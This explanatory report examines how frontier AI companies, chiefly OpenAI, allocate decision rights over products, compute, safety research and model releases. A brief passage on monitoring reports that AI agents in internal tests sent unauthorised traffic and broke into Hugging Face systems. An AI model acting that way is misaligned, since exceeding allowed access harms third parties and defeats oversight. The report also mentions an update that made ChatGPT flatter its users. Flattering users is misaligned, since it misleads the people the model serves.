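# Who decides at frontier AI companies: products, marketing, computing power and model releases

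## Who can decide what inside an AI company

A frontier AI company builds AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI build such models alongside other businesses. Like any software firm, all six must decide what to sell and how to sell it. They must also divide up expensive chips, which rarely cover everything their staff want to do, and judge whether a finished model is too dangerous to release.

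Decisions at frontier AI companies fall into four kinds. Product decisions determine what the company builds and offers, such as whether a chatbot should carry advertisements or remember earlier conversations. Marketing decisions determine how the company promotes its products, such as whether to pay for a television campaign or how boldly to describe a model's skill at medical questions. Compute decisions determine how the company divides its computing power ("compute"), chiefly AI chips and the hours they run. It is split mainly between training, which produces the next model, and inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Deployment decisions determine who, if anyone, may use a model and with what safeguards.

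An AI company can make a serious deployment decision before anyone outside has heard of the model, because it can start using the model internally before the public launch. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their most capable systems internally first, and some perhaps only internally. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about this use.

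The roles are similar across companies, though titles vary and one person often fills two of them. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The finance chief keeps the budget and deals with lenders and suppliers. The head of research wants chips for experiments and training runs, while the head of product wants them to serve customers. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, design safeguards and write the assessments that others use to make decisions.

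### Decision rights

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992), the economists Jensen and Meckling define a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. They use "right" to mean that the decision takes effect, not that it is morally approved. In principle, the board and chief executive's office of a modern corporation start with all of these rights, then delegate most of them through job descriptions, committee seats, budgets and custom.

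Top executives hand out decision rights because of what Jensen and Meckling call specific knowledge, which is hard to pass from one person to another. An engineer who has watched a training run for six weeks knows things about it that the chief executive could not absorb in an afternoon. Letting the engineer decide makes use of that knowledge, but the engineer also has his own aims, and the gap between employees' aims and the company's widens with each step away from the top. The best place for a decision right is the level at which moving it down one more step would lose as much through diverging aims as it gained in knowledge. Even there, by their account, the company will make some bad decisions because the decision-maker lacks knowledge and others because his aims differ from the company's.

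A model release fits this scheme poorly because no single level of the company has all the knowledge the decision needs. The testers know most about the model's flaws, the product team knows most about the customers, and the finance chief knows how many months of cash remain. Jensen and Meckling describe decisions that need the specific knowledge of widely separated people as particularly hard to organise.

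Their distinction between money budgets and physical budgets applies to chips. A manager with a money budget can hire fewer people and buy more equipment, but a manager with a physical budget can't swap one input for another. Research teams usually receive chips as a physical budget. A team with 5,000 chips may run experiments on them, but it may not rent them out and use the proceeds to hire forty researchers. Whoever divides the chips therefore indirectly makes many research decisions without reading a research proposal.

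Employees cannot sell their decision rights and keep the money, as a homeowner can with a house, so a firm has to steer them by measuring and rewarding what they do. Jensen and Meckling write that people soon notice when their employer rewards a different objective from the one it states. Whatever the mission statement says, a head of product whose bonus depends on user growth will see a two-month safety delay as a loss.

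### Proposing, approving, carrying out and monitoring

Several people usually take part in a single decision. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide the process into four steps: initiation (proposing the decision), ratification (approving it), implementation (carrying it out) and monitoring (measuring how the people responsible performed and rewarding them accordingly). They group initiation and implementation as "decision management", because the same people normally do both. They call ratification and monitoring "decision control".

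The argument for separating management from control is that managers of a large corporation make the decisions while shareholders bear the losses, whereas the owner of a corner shop does both. Managers may therefore favour projects that raise their own standing over projects that earn money, so somebody else should approve the projects and check the results. One executive may still propose some decisions and approve others, provided that nobody has exclusive management and control of the same decision. Accountants apply this rule on a small scale when they advise that the clerk who bills customers should not also record the payments.

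The board is at the top of the structure, with power to hire, fire and pay senior managers and to approve and monitor important decisions. Fama and Jensen add that, for this to work, the board must hear about top managers from their subordinates as well as from the managers themselves, and managers who sit on the board need protection from reprisals. They are fairly relaxed about dominant chief executives. They suspect that most of these executives are good at working with the controls and have not suppressed them, and they point out that boards regularly remove executives who had seemed untouchable. Where one person really does both manage and control, they expect the organisation to suffer in competition.

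That expectation is weaker for AI safety than for ordinary waste, for two reasons. First, the separation that Fama and Jensen describe protects the people whose money is at stake. If a model helps somebody carry out a cyberattack, much of the damage harms strangers, and a board could serve its shareholders faithfully and still approve the release. Second, Fama and Jensen argue that the organisations that survive are those that deliver what customers want at the lowest price. Controls that protect strangers raise costs, and customers may not pay for them.

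Some AI companies have adopted unusual legal forms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. The board of such a company must by law balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a stated public purpose. This duty does not necessarily change any particular decision.

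### Formal and real authority

Boards approve many things they barely understand. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Shareholders have limited control over their board, the board may follow the top executives, and the executives often approve the divisions' proposals with little scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole attribute this to differences in information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims do not conflict too much, because without his knowledge she might choose something worse.

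Their model makes this exact. A superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. She succeeds with probability E and he with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If she fails and he succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, which gives her on average only a fraction α of B. The closer their aims, the closer α is to 1. Learning costs her effort, g(E). Her expected benefit is therefore

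E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E).

In an example with invented numbers, a board holds all of the formal authority but has a 10% chance of understanding a proposal well enough to form its own view, while the executives who bring it have a 90% chance. The board's preference prevails in 10% of cases, and the executives' preference prevails in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). In the remaining 9%, nobody knows enough and nothing happens.

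Several common conditions lower E. A superior with too many matters to handle cannot study each one, and an urgent decision leaves no time for study. Intervention is harder still when several superiors must agree before any of them can step in. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who get involved only after the papers are finished usually have to approve them. A subordinate whose aims differ sharply from those of a powerful superior may also tell her less, for fear of what she would do with the information.

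The theoretical model assumes that a subordinate's project benefits the superior on average, which is why she approves it even when she is uninformed. That assumption is reasonable for most business proposals, but it may be false for an AI model that might do severe harm. The superior can also always do nothing, for a known payoff of zero. A board that cannot tell whether a release is safe, and that takes the worst case seriously, therefore has grounds to refuse. If such boards approve anyway, the likely reason is that doing nothing has drawbacks too, which is why the drawbacks of delay weigh so heavily on the people who approve releases.

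### One release through the four steps

OpenAI's published rules are a useful example because they name a body for most of the steps. First, researchers finish a model, the product side proposes offering it, and staff prepare the evidence. OpenAI describes two reports on each such model, including a Safeguards Report that covers the planned protections and how well they work. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members come from across the company. The SAG assesses the risk that remains after the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

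A company's leaders decide whether to approve a model's release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leaders can accept or reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions. The *Preparedness Framework* is a frontier safety framework, meaning a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Once leaders approve a release, engineers open access to the model and switch on the safeguards. OpenAI (2025) assigns monitoring to its platform safety teams, which watch how people use the model, act against abuse and pass what they learn back to the safety teams that work at earlier stages.

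Under Fama and Jensen's scheme, the separation between proposing and approving a release is weak, because the leaders who approve it also run the company that wants to sell it. The SAG is separate from the sales side but only advises, so the real separation has to come from the SSC. The SAG may still have more real authority than its advisory role suggests, because leaders who have not run the tests themselves depend on its interpretation of them, and an executive who rejects a written warning leaves a record.

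Stop authority, the power to halt a training run or a release, is different from the power to advise. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who can stop a system, and do not count the ability to recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns. They also argue that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run or which incidents to class as minor, can make it almost inevitable. If they are right, a formal vote just before launch is a poor guide to who really decides.

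Monitoring can fail for lack of information even when somebody has the power to act. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI engineers noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in internal tests were sending some unauthorised traffic. The engineers could have raised the alarm, but they did not understand the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July. By then, agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

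### Why scarce chips turn every question into one about money

Product, marketing, research and safety teams all draw on the same supply of chips. A free feature for millions of users takes inference capacity, and so does serving the people a successful advertising campaign brings in. Safety tests and training runs also use chips. The best documented case is OpenAI's division of its chips between research and ChatGPT. When chips are short, giving them to one team means refusing another, and the easiest way to compare the two uses is by how much each would earn.

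Who decides on computing power matters because the sums are so large. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. According to a passage of the prospectus reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the company expects to pay SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expects in December 2026. The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that most of Anthropic's cloud agreements are noncancelable and that the company must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

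Under a contract of that kind, the company pays the rent whether the chip serves customers, trains a model, runs a safety experiment or sits idle. The rent is therefore irrelevant when deciding whether to use the chip for research. The relevant cost is the opportunity cost, meaning what the chip would have earned in its best other use.

An example with invented figures shows the size of the thing. A company has 100,000 chips and gives 5% of them, or 5,000, to safety research. Each chip could instead earn $4 an hour serving customers, and a year has 8,760 hours. The forgone income is

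5,000 × 8,760 × $4 = $175.2 million a year.

A finance chief can put that amount on a slide, where it will look like the price of safety research, even though no supplier ever bills the company for it.

The figure could be too high, because it depends on customers using all 5,000 chips day and night and on the company selling the extra capacity without cutting its price. If customers used the chips 60% of the time, the forgone income would be about $105 million, and if the company already had idle chips, it would be close to zero. The $4 an hour is also income, not profit, since serving customers has its own expenses. But the figure could be too low if the best alternative use is training a better model, because an hour on each chip may then be worth far more than $4.

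The largest omission is the value of the research. Suppose an accident would cost the company $20 billion. If the research lowers the chance of that accident by one percentage point, it is worth $200 million and pays for itself, but if it lowers the chance by half a point, it is worth $100 million and looks like a loss. Nobody can measure a difference that small. The calculation also counts only the company's own losses, not the harm an accident would do to other people.

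Aghion and Tirole's distinction between hard and soft information fits well with the competition for chips between paying customers and safety research. The other party can verify hard information but has to take soft information on trust. The price of an hour of inference and the length of the customer queue are fairly hard, while a safety researcher's belief that an experiment will matter in two years is soft. A chief executive can check the customer figures but not the researcher's belief, which favours paying customers even if she has no particular preference for them. One way to protect safety research is to set aside a fixed share of chips in advance, so that researchers don't have to win the argument again each quarter.

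### How far to trust the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves or from journalists, and different sources are good for different things.

Published rules are the best evidence of who has formal authority to approve a release, but they are poor evidence of who really decides, because they cannot show whether the designated person read the file. Some now carry legal weight. OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI notes that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, and these are presumably the ones it could drop most easily.

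Filings with a securities regulator rank a little higher, because investors can sue over false statements. The regulator does not vouch for them, as the usual notice on the cover of Anthropic's filing states. Even a careful filing leaves room for interpretation about who holds real authority. Anthropic states that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove the directors who will form a majority of the board. From the same document, thezvi concludes that the founders will largely run the company and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

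Sworn testimony is the strongest commonly available evidence of what happened, because witnesses who lie risk prosecution and opposing lawyers can confront them with emails. But witnesses answer only the questions lawyers ask, they remember events in ways that suit their side, and a lawsuit covers little beyond the events in dispute. Interviews with named people are the next strongest, because the speakers' reputations are at stake and others can contradict them. Still, executives tend to describe their own decisions as orderly, and former employees may have a grudge against the company or own shares in it.

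Reports from unnamed sources are often the only evidence of who really has authority, because few people will say on the record that the chief executive overruled the safety team. These reports are also the hardest evidence to assess, because readers cannot judge the source's motive or how close the source was to the decision. Such a report deserves more weight when a second outlet confirms it through its own sources, when the reporter has seen documents, or when the company confirms part of it, but a refusal to comment is not evidence either way.

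Figures for compute spending also need care, because writers can choose a larger or smaller one to suit their argument. The Wall Street Journal report put Anthropic's cloud commitments at around $450 billion. The Information, cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, estimated the compute agreements of the eleven months to August 2026 at up to $517 billion. The figure in thezvi is roughly $800 billion. The three figures probably cover different contracts and dates, so all three could be correct.

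Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test for stop authority. They require a named person who owns the decision, a date when the arrangement takes effect, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the company has either used or tested in front of independent observers. Without that last item, they write, a stop authority is "a claim, not a fact". They do not treat the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops may mean either vigilance or poor earlier work. They find the number of decisions that changed after a challenge to be the most informative count.

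## How OpenAI divides its computing power

In a 2025 interview reported by Business Insider, OpenAI's co-founder and president, Greg Brockman, explained how the company divides its chips. Top executives split the chips between research and products. The heads of research then divide the research share among their projects, and a small team moves chips between projects as needs change.

This leaves each decision roughly to the people with the knowledge to make it. Executives can weigh a research programme against a product launch, research heads know which experiments look promising, and the small team knows which chips will be idle next week. The team may have more influence than its rank suggests, because an executive who wants 2,000 chips by Monday has to ask the team where they could come from.

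Brockman was describing his own company. Most of the evidence on how the procedure works under pressure comes from current and former employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, and OpenAI disputes some of what they said.

### Who holds these powers after the departures of 2026

In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran products and the business side, were at the top of the procedure. Simo went on medical leave in April 2026 and later gave up the role to recover from a chronic illness, according to Mint. Two more executives left within days of each other in August. Brad Lightcap, who had moved from chief operating officer to special projects, left after eight years at the company, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after less than one. Dali Rajic, previously president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, took Dresser's job. Brockman told CNBC that outsiders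 scrutinise OpenAI's departures more than other companies', and that he and Altman were each "a constant".

Brockman's role grew as the others left. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by The Verge that Altman remains chief executive while Brockman runs day-to-day operations. Heath (2025), in *Q&A*, had already described Brockman as overseeing Stargate, the programme under which OpenAI arranges data centres and chips with companies such as Oracle, Nvidia and AMD. Altman and Brockman therefore most likely decide how to divide computing power between research and products, though this is an inference from their jobs.

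If the inference is right, the man who arranges the supply of chips also helps decide how they are used. Someone who has committed his company to a very large data centre has a reason to prefer uses that will pay for it. Fama and Jensen would want someone else to approve and check such choices, but only the board is above Altman and Brockman.

The second step looks more stable. In early 2026 Mark Chen was chief research officer and Jakub Pachocki was chief scientist. A dispute described below suggests that Pachocki could refuse resources even to a vice-president of research.

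### The promise of 20% for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI appeared to reserve a fixed share of its chips for safety research. It announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to their work.

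In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said its chips came out of the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

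Researchers who needed more chips between the quarterly meetings could ask for "flex" compute, or extra capacity outside the budget. Leaders routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests, according to these sources. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn's requests for comment. The team published some work, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

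One source also told Kahn that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The differences are large because an AI company's supply of chips grows quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and had 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the next four years. Then 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 would be 20 units, while 5% of each year's compute would total 200 units and 20% would total 800.

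| Meaning of the promise | Share in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20 units in total, 5 a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 units in total, 17 of them in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The words "secured to date" tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. That rules out the last row, though a casual reader of the announcement would probably have understood the promise that way. Even the generous first row comes to 80 units out of 4,000, or 2% of all the compute the company would have used over the period.

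"Secured" is also vague. It could mean chips already running or chips under contract for delivery two years later. The promise did not specify a unit either. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the team would have received different amounts of computing power by 2027 depending on whether the promised amount was fixed in chip-hours, money or calculations.

The ambiguity gives OpenAI a partial defence. The team existed for about ten months, and if most of its compute was due in the fourth year, a small share in the first broke no promise. Kahn does not say how much compute the team received, so even the reading of 5% a year remains possible. But the defence does not explain why leaders kept refusing the team's requests for more when it had so little, and OpenAI disbanded the team that would have received the later instalments.

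Kahn's sources agree on the main point, and Leike partly supports them under his own name, having written after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources were close to the team, however, and may have seen its needs more clearly than other teams'. They disagree about the timing. Five said that the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to dismiss Altman and staff pressure brought Altman back. One said that it had troubled the team from the beginning. The five accounts suggest that the team suffered because of a quarrel among executives, while the other suggests that OpenAI never budgeted for its promise at all.

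OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Brockman answered Leike publicly, thanking him and writing that the company must "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They did not address the chips in the passages Kahn quotes.

Either way, OpenAI allocated computing power through its quarterly procedure rather than according to its public promise. The promise had no annual figure and no agreed measure, and nobody with power over the budget seems to have been responsible for it. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing to argue successfully for its chips, and he stopped working at the company after November 2023. The test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for a stop authority would have revealed the promise's weakness on the day OpenAI made it.

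### Credits and the "code red"

Researchers outside safety later made similar complaints. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report from early 2026, is based on interviews with ten current and former employees. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits" before starting a project. People close to the company said that those who did not work on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, often got no credits or too few to test their ideas.

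In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code. According to the employees, OpenAI had been moving resources from experimental work to the language models that power ChatGPT.

Chen rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers themselves had started. He gave no percentage and did not say what he counted as foundational.

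Chen and the employees could all be telling the truth. Suppose a company gives 60,000 of its 100,000 chips to research, with 40,000 for language models and 20,000 for other research. It then moves 15,000 chips from other research to language models. Research still has 60% of the chips, so the split between research and products, which top executives control, is unchanged. But researchers outside language models have lost three quarters of their chips, and much of the language-model work that gained them will end up in the next version of ChatGPT.

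OpenAI would not be unusual in devoting most of its compute to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the company's prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026. If the published version contains comparable figures, outsiders will be able to check at least the first half of Chen's claim.

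The clearest individual case is Jerry Tworek, the vice-president who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Tworek wanted to work on continuous learning, in which a model learns from new data over time without losing what it already knows. People close to him said leaders rejected his requests for computing power and staff, and that the disagreement ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do at OpenAI.

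This outcome may reflect scientific judgment as well as money. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Making that judgment is a chief scientist's job, and he may well have been right. But the procedure is biased against researchers who hope to replace the current design, because they must get chips from the people who have staked the company on it.

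There is also a business case for concentrating on ChatGPT. A former employee told the Financial Times that companies racing to have the best model every quarter need to focus on what they know best. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argued that the company's real advantage is its hundreds of millions of users, who are harder for a rival to take than a technical lead. In her view, using chips to keep those users is worthwhile even if another company has the better model for a while.

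### The end of Sora

Sora, OpenAI's video-generation model, lost out in this competition for computing power. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E had felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT, according to people familiar with the matter. By late April 2026 OpenAI was cutting the Sora app to save money, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried.

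Brockman gave a technical reason in an interview that Versolexis transcribed unofficially. He called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series and said pursuing both was very hard for the company. He added that OpenAI is continuing the research behind Sora for use in robotics.

His reason is consistent with the financial one. A separate branch needs its own training runs and specialists, and progress on GPT models does little to improve it. Closing the app also freed the chips that were generating videos for users. The decision therefore released chips from both products and research, and it is hard to say which of the two budgets Sora belonged to. Brockman's three steps are probably less separate in practice than they sound.

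### Finance staff and the forecast of demand

OpenAI's finance department also has a part in the process. A company job notice, *Director of Product Finance, Compute & Infrastructure Demand*, makes the director responsible for a combined forecast of how much compute OpenAI's products will need. The director is to develop ways to measure the return on compute spending for each product, feature and group of users, and to study how response speed and answer length affect profit margins. The job includes running a regular forum on the economics of compute, with staff from product, infrastructure, capacity planning and finance, and preparing material for executives and the board.

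The notice says the forecast will "inform" planning and allocation decisions, but it gives the director no power to allocate chips. Even so, whoever prepares the figures can gain real authority when the people above have little time to check them. Suppose the forecast shows that paying customers will need 70,000 of the 100,000 chips available next quarter. An executive who wants to give research 40,000 must then explain why customers should get 10,000 fewer than they need. Without the forecast, she would be choosing between two requests of roughly equal standing.

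Customer figures already have an advantage over researchers' expectations because they can be checked, and the director's role adds to it by covering only products on the market. By the time it posted the job notice, OpenAI wanted someone to calculate the return on compute for each feature. The notice doesn't show how much weight executives give to the resulting forecasts.

### The finance chief, the board and the data-centre contracts

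OpenAI makes its largest compute decision before it divides any chips, when it signs contracts for data centres that will open years later. Altman long pursued what the Wall Street Journal called a "buy everything" strategy, arguing that a shortage of compute was the main limit on OpenAI's growth. His deals in 2025 left the company with about $600 billion in future spending commitments. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, and the board supported the strategy at the time.

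Their support weakened when growth slowed. The Journal reported in Mint, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI missed its internal goal of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. ChatGPT also missed its revenue target for the year, and the company missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and business customers. Friar told other leaders that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. Directors examined the data-centre deals more closely and questioned Altman's efforts to get even more capacity.

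Altman and Friar denied any rift in a joint statement. They wrote that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", and called any suggestion that they were divided or pulling back "ridiculous". Their denial is some evidence against a rift, since they are named and the people who described one are not. But a finance chief preparing a company for the stock market could hardly have signed anything else. In the quoted remarks, they also did not deny that Friar had worried aloud about paying for the contracts, and she could have had that worry while still wanting as much compute as the company can afford.

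Friar's position was weaker than a finance chief's usually is, according to press reports that also relied on unnamed sources. She reported to Simo instead of Altman, and Altman left her out of some meetings about finances. The reporting line mattered more, because Simo ran the products that used the chips. Until Simo left, Friar answered to an executive whose spending she was supposed to check. Friar did have access to the board. The Journal describes her telling directors that OpenAI needed better internal controls before it could meet the reporting standards of a public company.

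Friar had reservations about listing OpenAI on the stock market in 2026, while Altman favoured a faster schedule. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, reported that by August Friar was telling staff the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. That plan was closer to Friar's position than to Altman's, but her advice may not have been the cause, since executives were also concerned about safety and an uncertain economy.

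The doubters had less visible success on compute. In August OpenAI was planning to lease a data centre in Ohio, designed for up to 8 gigawatts, whose first phase should open in 2028. SB Energy will build and operate it, and Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide guarantees connected to the project. The board's questions did not stop OpenAI from adding to its obligations, though they may have affected the terms of such deals, for example by pushing more of the risk onto partners.

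### Commitments and revenue by December 2026

OpenAI had committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to a December 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That is $150 billion more than the Journal's April figure, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same contracts.

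OpenAI's income is smaller than this and harder to establish. In 2025 the company spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). That revenue beat the company's own target. The miss reported by the Journal concerned ChatGPT alone.

For 2026, most reports give a revenue run rate. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product usage. It was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. The November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. The Journal's sources blamed much of the shortfall on a cool reception for GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI released after the popular GPT-6.

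Revenue had been growing very fast before the stall. Brockman told a conference in November that annualised revenue had grown 70% in the third quarter (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). He attributed this to business customers, who now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, up from about 30%. Growth that swings from 70% in one quarter to roughly zero over the next two months is a poor guide for planning data centres, which take years to build.

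Reports in late September had put the run rate near $70 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which is reposted market commentary and weak evidence, attributes the difference to partners' gross revenue. If a customer pays a partner $100 for access to OpenAI's models and the partner keeps $30, the gross figure is $100, but OpenAI receives only $70 that it can put towards a data centre.

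Run rate also differs from revenue for the year. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information that Reuters summarised in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). That implies about $35 billion for 2026, well under the $50 billion run rate, because the company was earning much less in January than in November. According to the same report, OpenAI expects its cash burn (cash going out minus cash coming in) to be $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

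OpenAI said that it ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which lets it plan for the long term. If most of that is cash, it would cover the expected burn through 2027 with a good deal left over, even if 2027 revenue were $75 billion instead of $105 billion and the whole $30 billion difference came out of cash.

The difficulty comes later, from 2027 to 2030. Spread evenly over those four years, $750 billion is about $188 billion a year, nearly four times the November run rate. This is only a rough guide, because the real payments will not be even and OpenAI may already have made some of them. New investors are also harder to find than they were. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was struggling in December to close a $20 billion funding round.

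OpenAI publicly responded to the reports by saying that its business is still young, that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, and that its newer sources of income were growing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that the businesses the company mentioned to Fortune were advertising and cybersecurity products.

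### Revenue as the test for using chips

On 3 December 2026, the day the Journal published its report, Brockman sent staff a memo on how to choose between projects. He wrote that OpenAI's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue". He told staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and not to chase "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". He also told them to plan around six months instead of two years.

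Brockman wrote in the memo that greater efficiency would let OpenAI put more compute to "revenue-generating purposes", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by CNBC. For example, he wrote, if the same spending on marketing or compute would win more weekly users in one region but more expected revenue in another, staff should choose the revenue, other things being equal. He added that OpenAI will sometimes build features first for people and companies who can pay, and that the income will help make those features cheap enough for everyone else.

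Time-discounting means counting a dollar that arrives later as worth less than a dollar today. With a yearly discount rate r, revenue R that arrives after t years has a present value of

R ÷ (1 + r)^t.

In a hypothetical example, two projects use the same chips. One brings in $60 million after six months, and the other brings in $100 million after two years. At a discount rate of 10%, the faster project is worth about $57 million today and the slower one about $83 million. At 50%, the faster project is worth about $49 million and the slower one about $44 million. The order changes at a rate of about 41%. Brockman doesn't give a rate in the quoted passage, but he also wrote that "two years is an eternity in AI", which suggests a high one.

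Under the memo, Altman and Brockman can still split the chips as they like, and the research heads can still divide their share, but different arguments now win. A product manager can cite the president's own words when asking for chips, while a researcher whose results may matter in 2029 has to argue for an exception. If weekly users are suspect because they are one step away from revenue, research into controlling future systems is much harder to justify, since it is many more steps away and may never earn anything.

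Brockman allowed for exceptions, writing that OpenAI would keep making long-term bets, such as developing drugs with AI, and investing to stay at the frontier of reasoning models. He also wrote that the company would "thread safety and security through everything we do". In the passages that Mint and Constantin quote, he did not specify a share of the chips for any of these assurances, so they are looser than the 2023 promise, which included a number.

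Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* reported Brockman's argument that the world will never have enough compute to meet demand. If he is right, any chip used for research could always be serving a paying customer instead. The autumn of 2026 gives some reason to doubt this, because customers spent less than OpenAI had planned for and some of the chips meant for them may have been underused. OpenAI gives up less revenue by lending chips to researchers in such a quarter, so it would be a good time to do so. But executives are also most anxious about money then, and least inclined to approve work that will not pay for years.

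## Product and marketing decisions for ChatGPT

In a December 2026 memo, Brockman declared revenue the test for projects across OpenAI. Revenue and usage had competed with other considerations in several earlier decisions about ChatGPT. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o model in May 2024 after a single week of safety tests. In April 2025 it released an update that made the chatbot flatter its users. It began showing advertisements in early 2026. It also planned an "adult mode" for erotic conversations but later shelved it.

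The best evidence is about the flattery update, because OpenAI published a long account of its mistake. Most of the detail about the GPT-4o launch and the adult mode comes from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers, and OpenAI disputes some of it.

### GPT-4o and the May launch date

OpenAI's leaders chose a date in May 2024 to launch GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT. Staff first had to test it under the company's new preparedness rules, which cover catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the date. The Post also reported that OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process" and objected that the company had arranged the party before it knew whether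 the model was safe.

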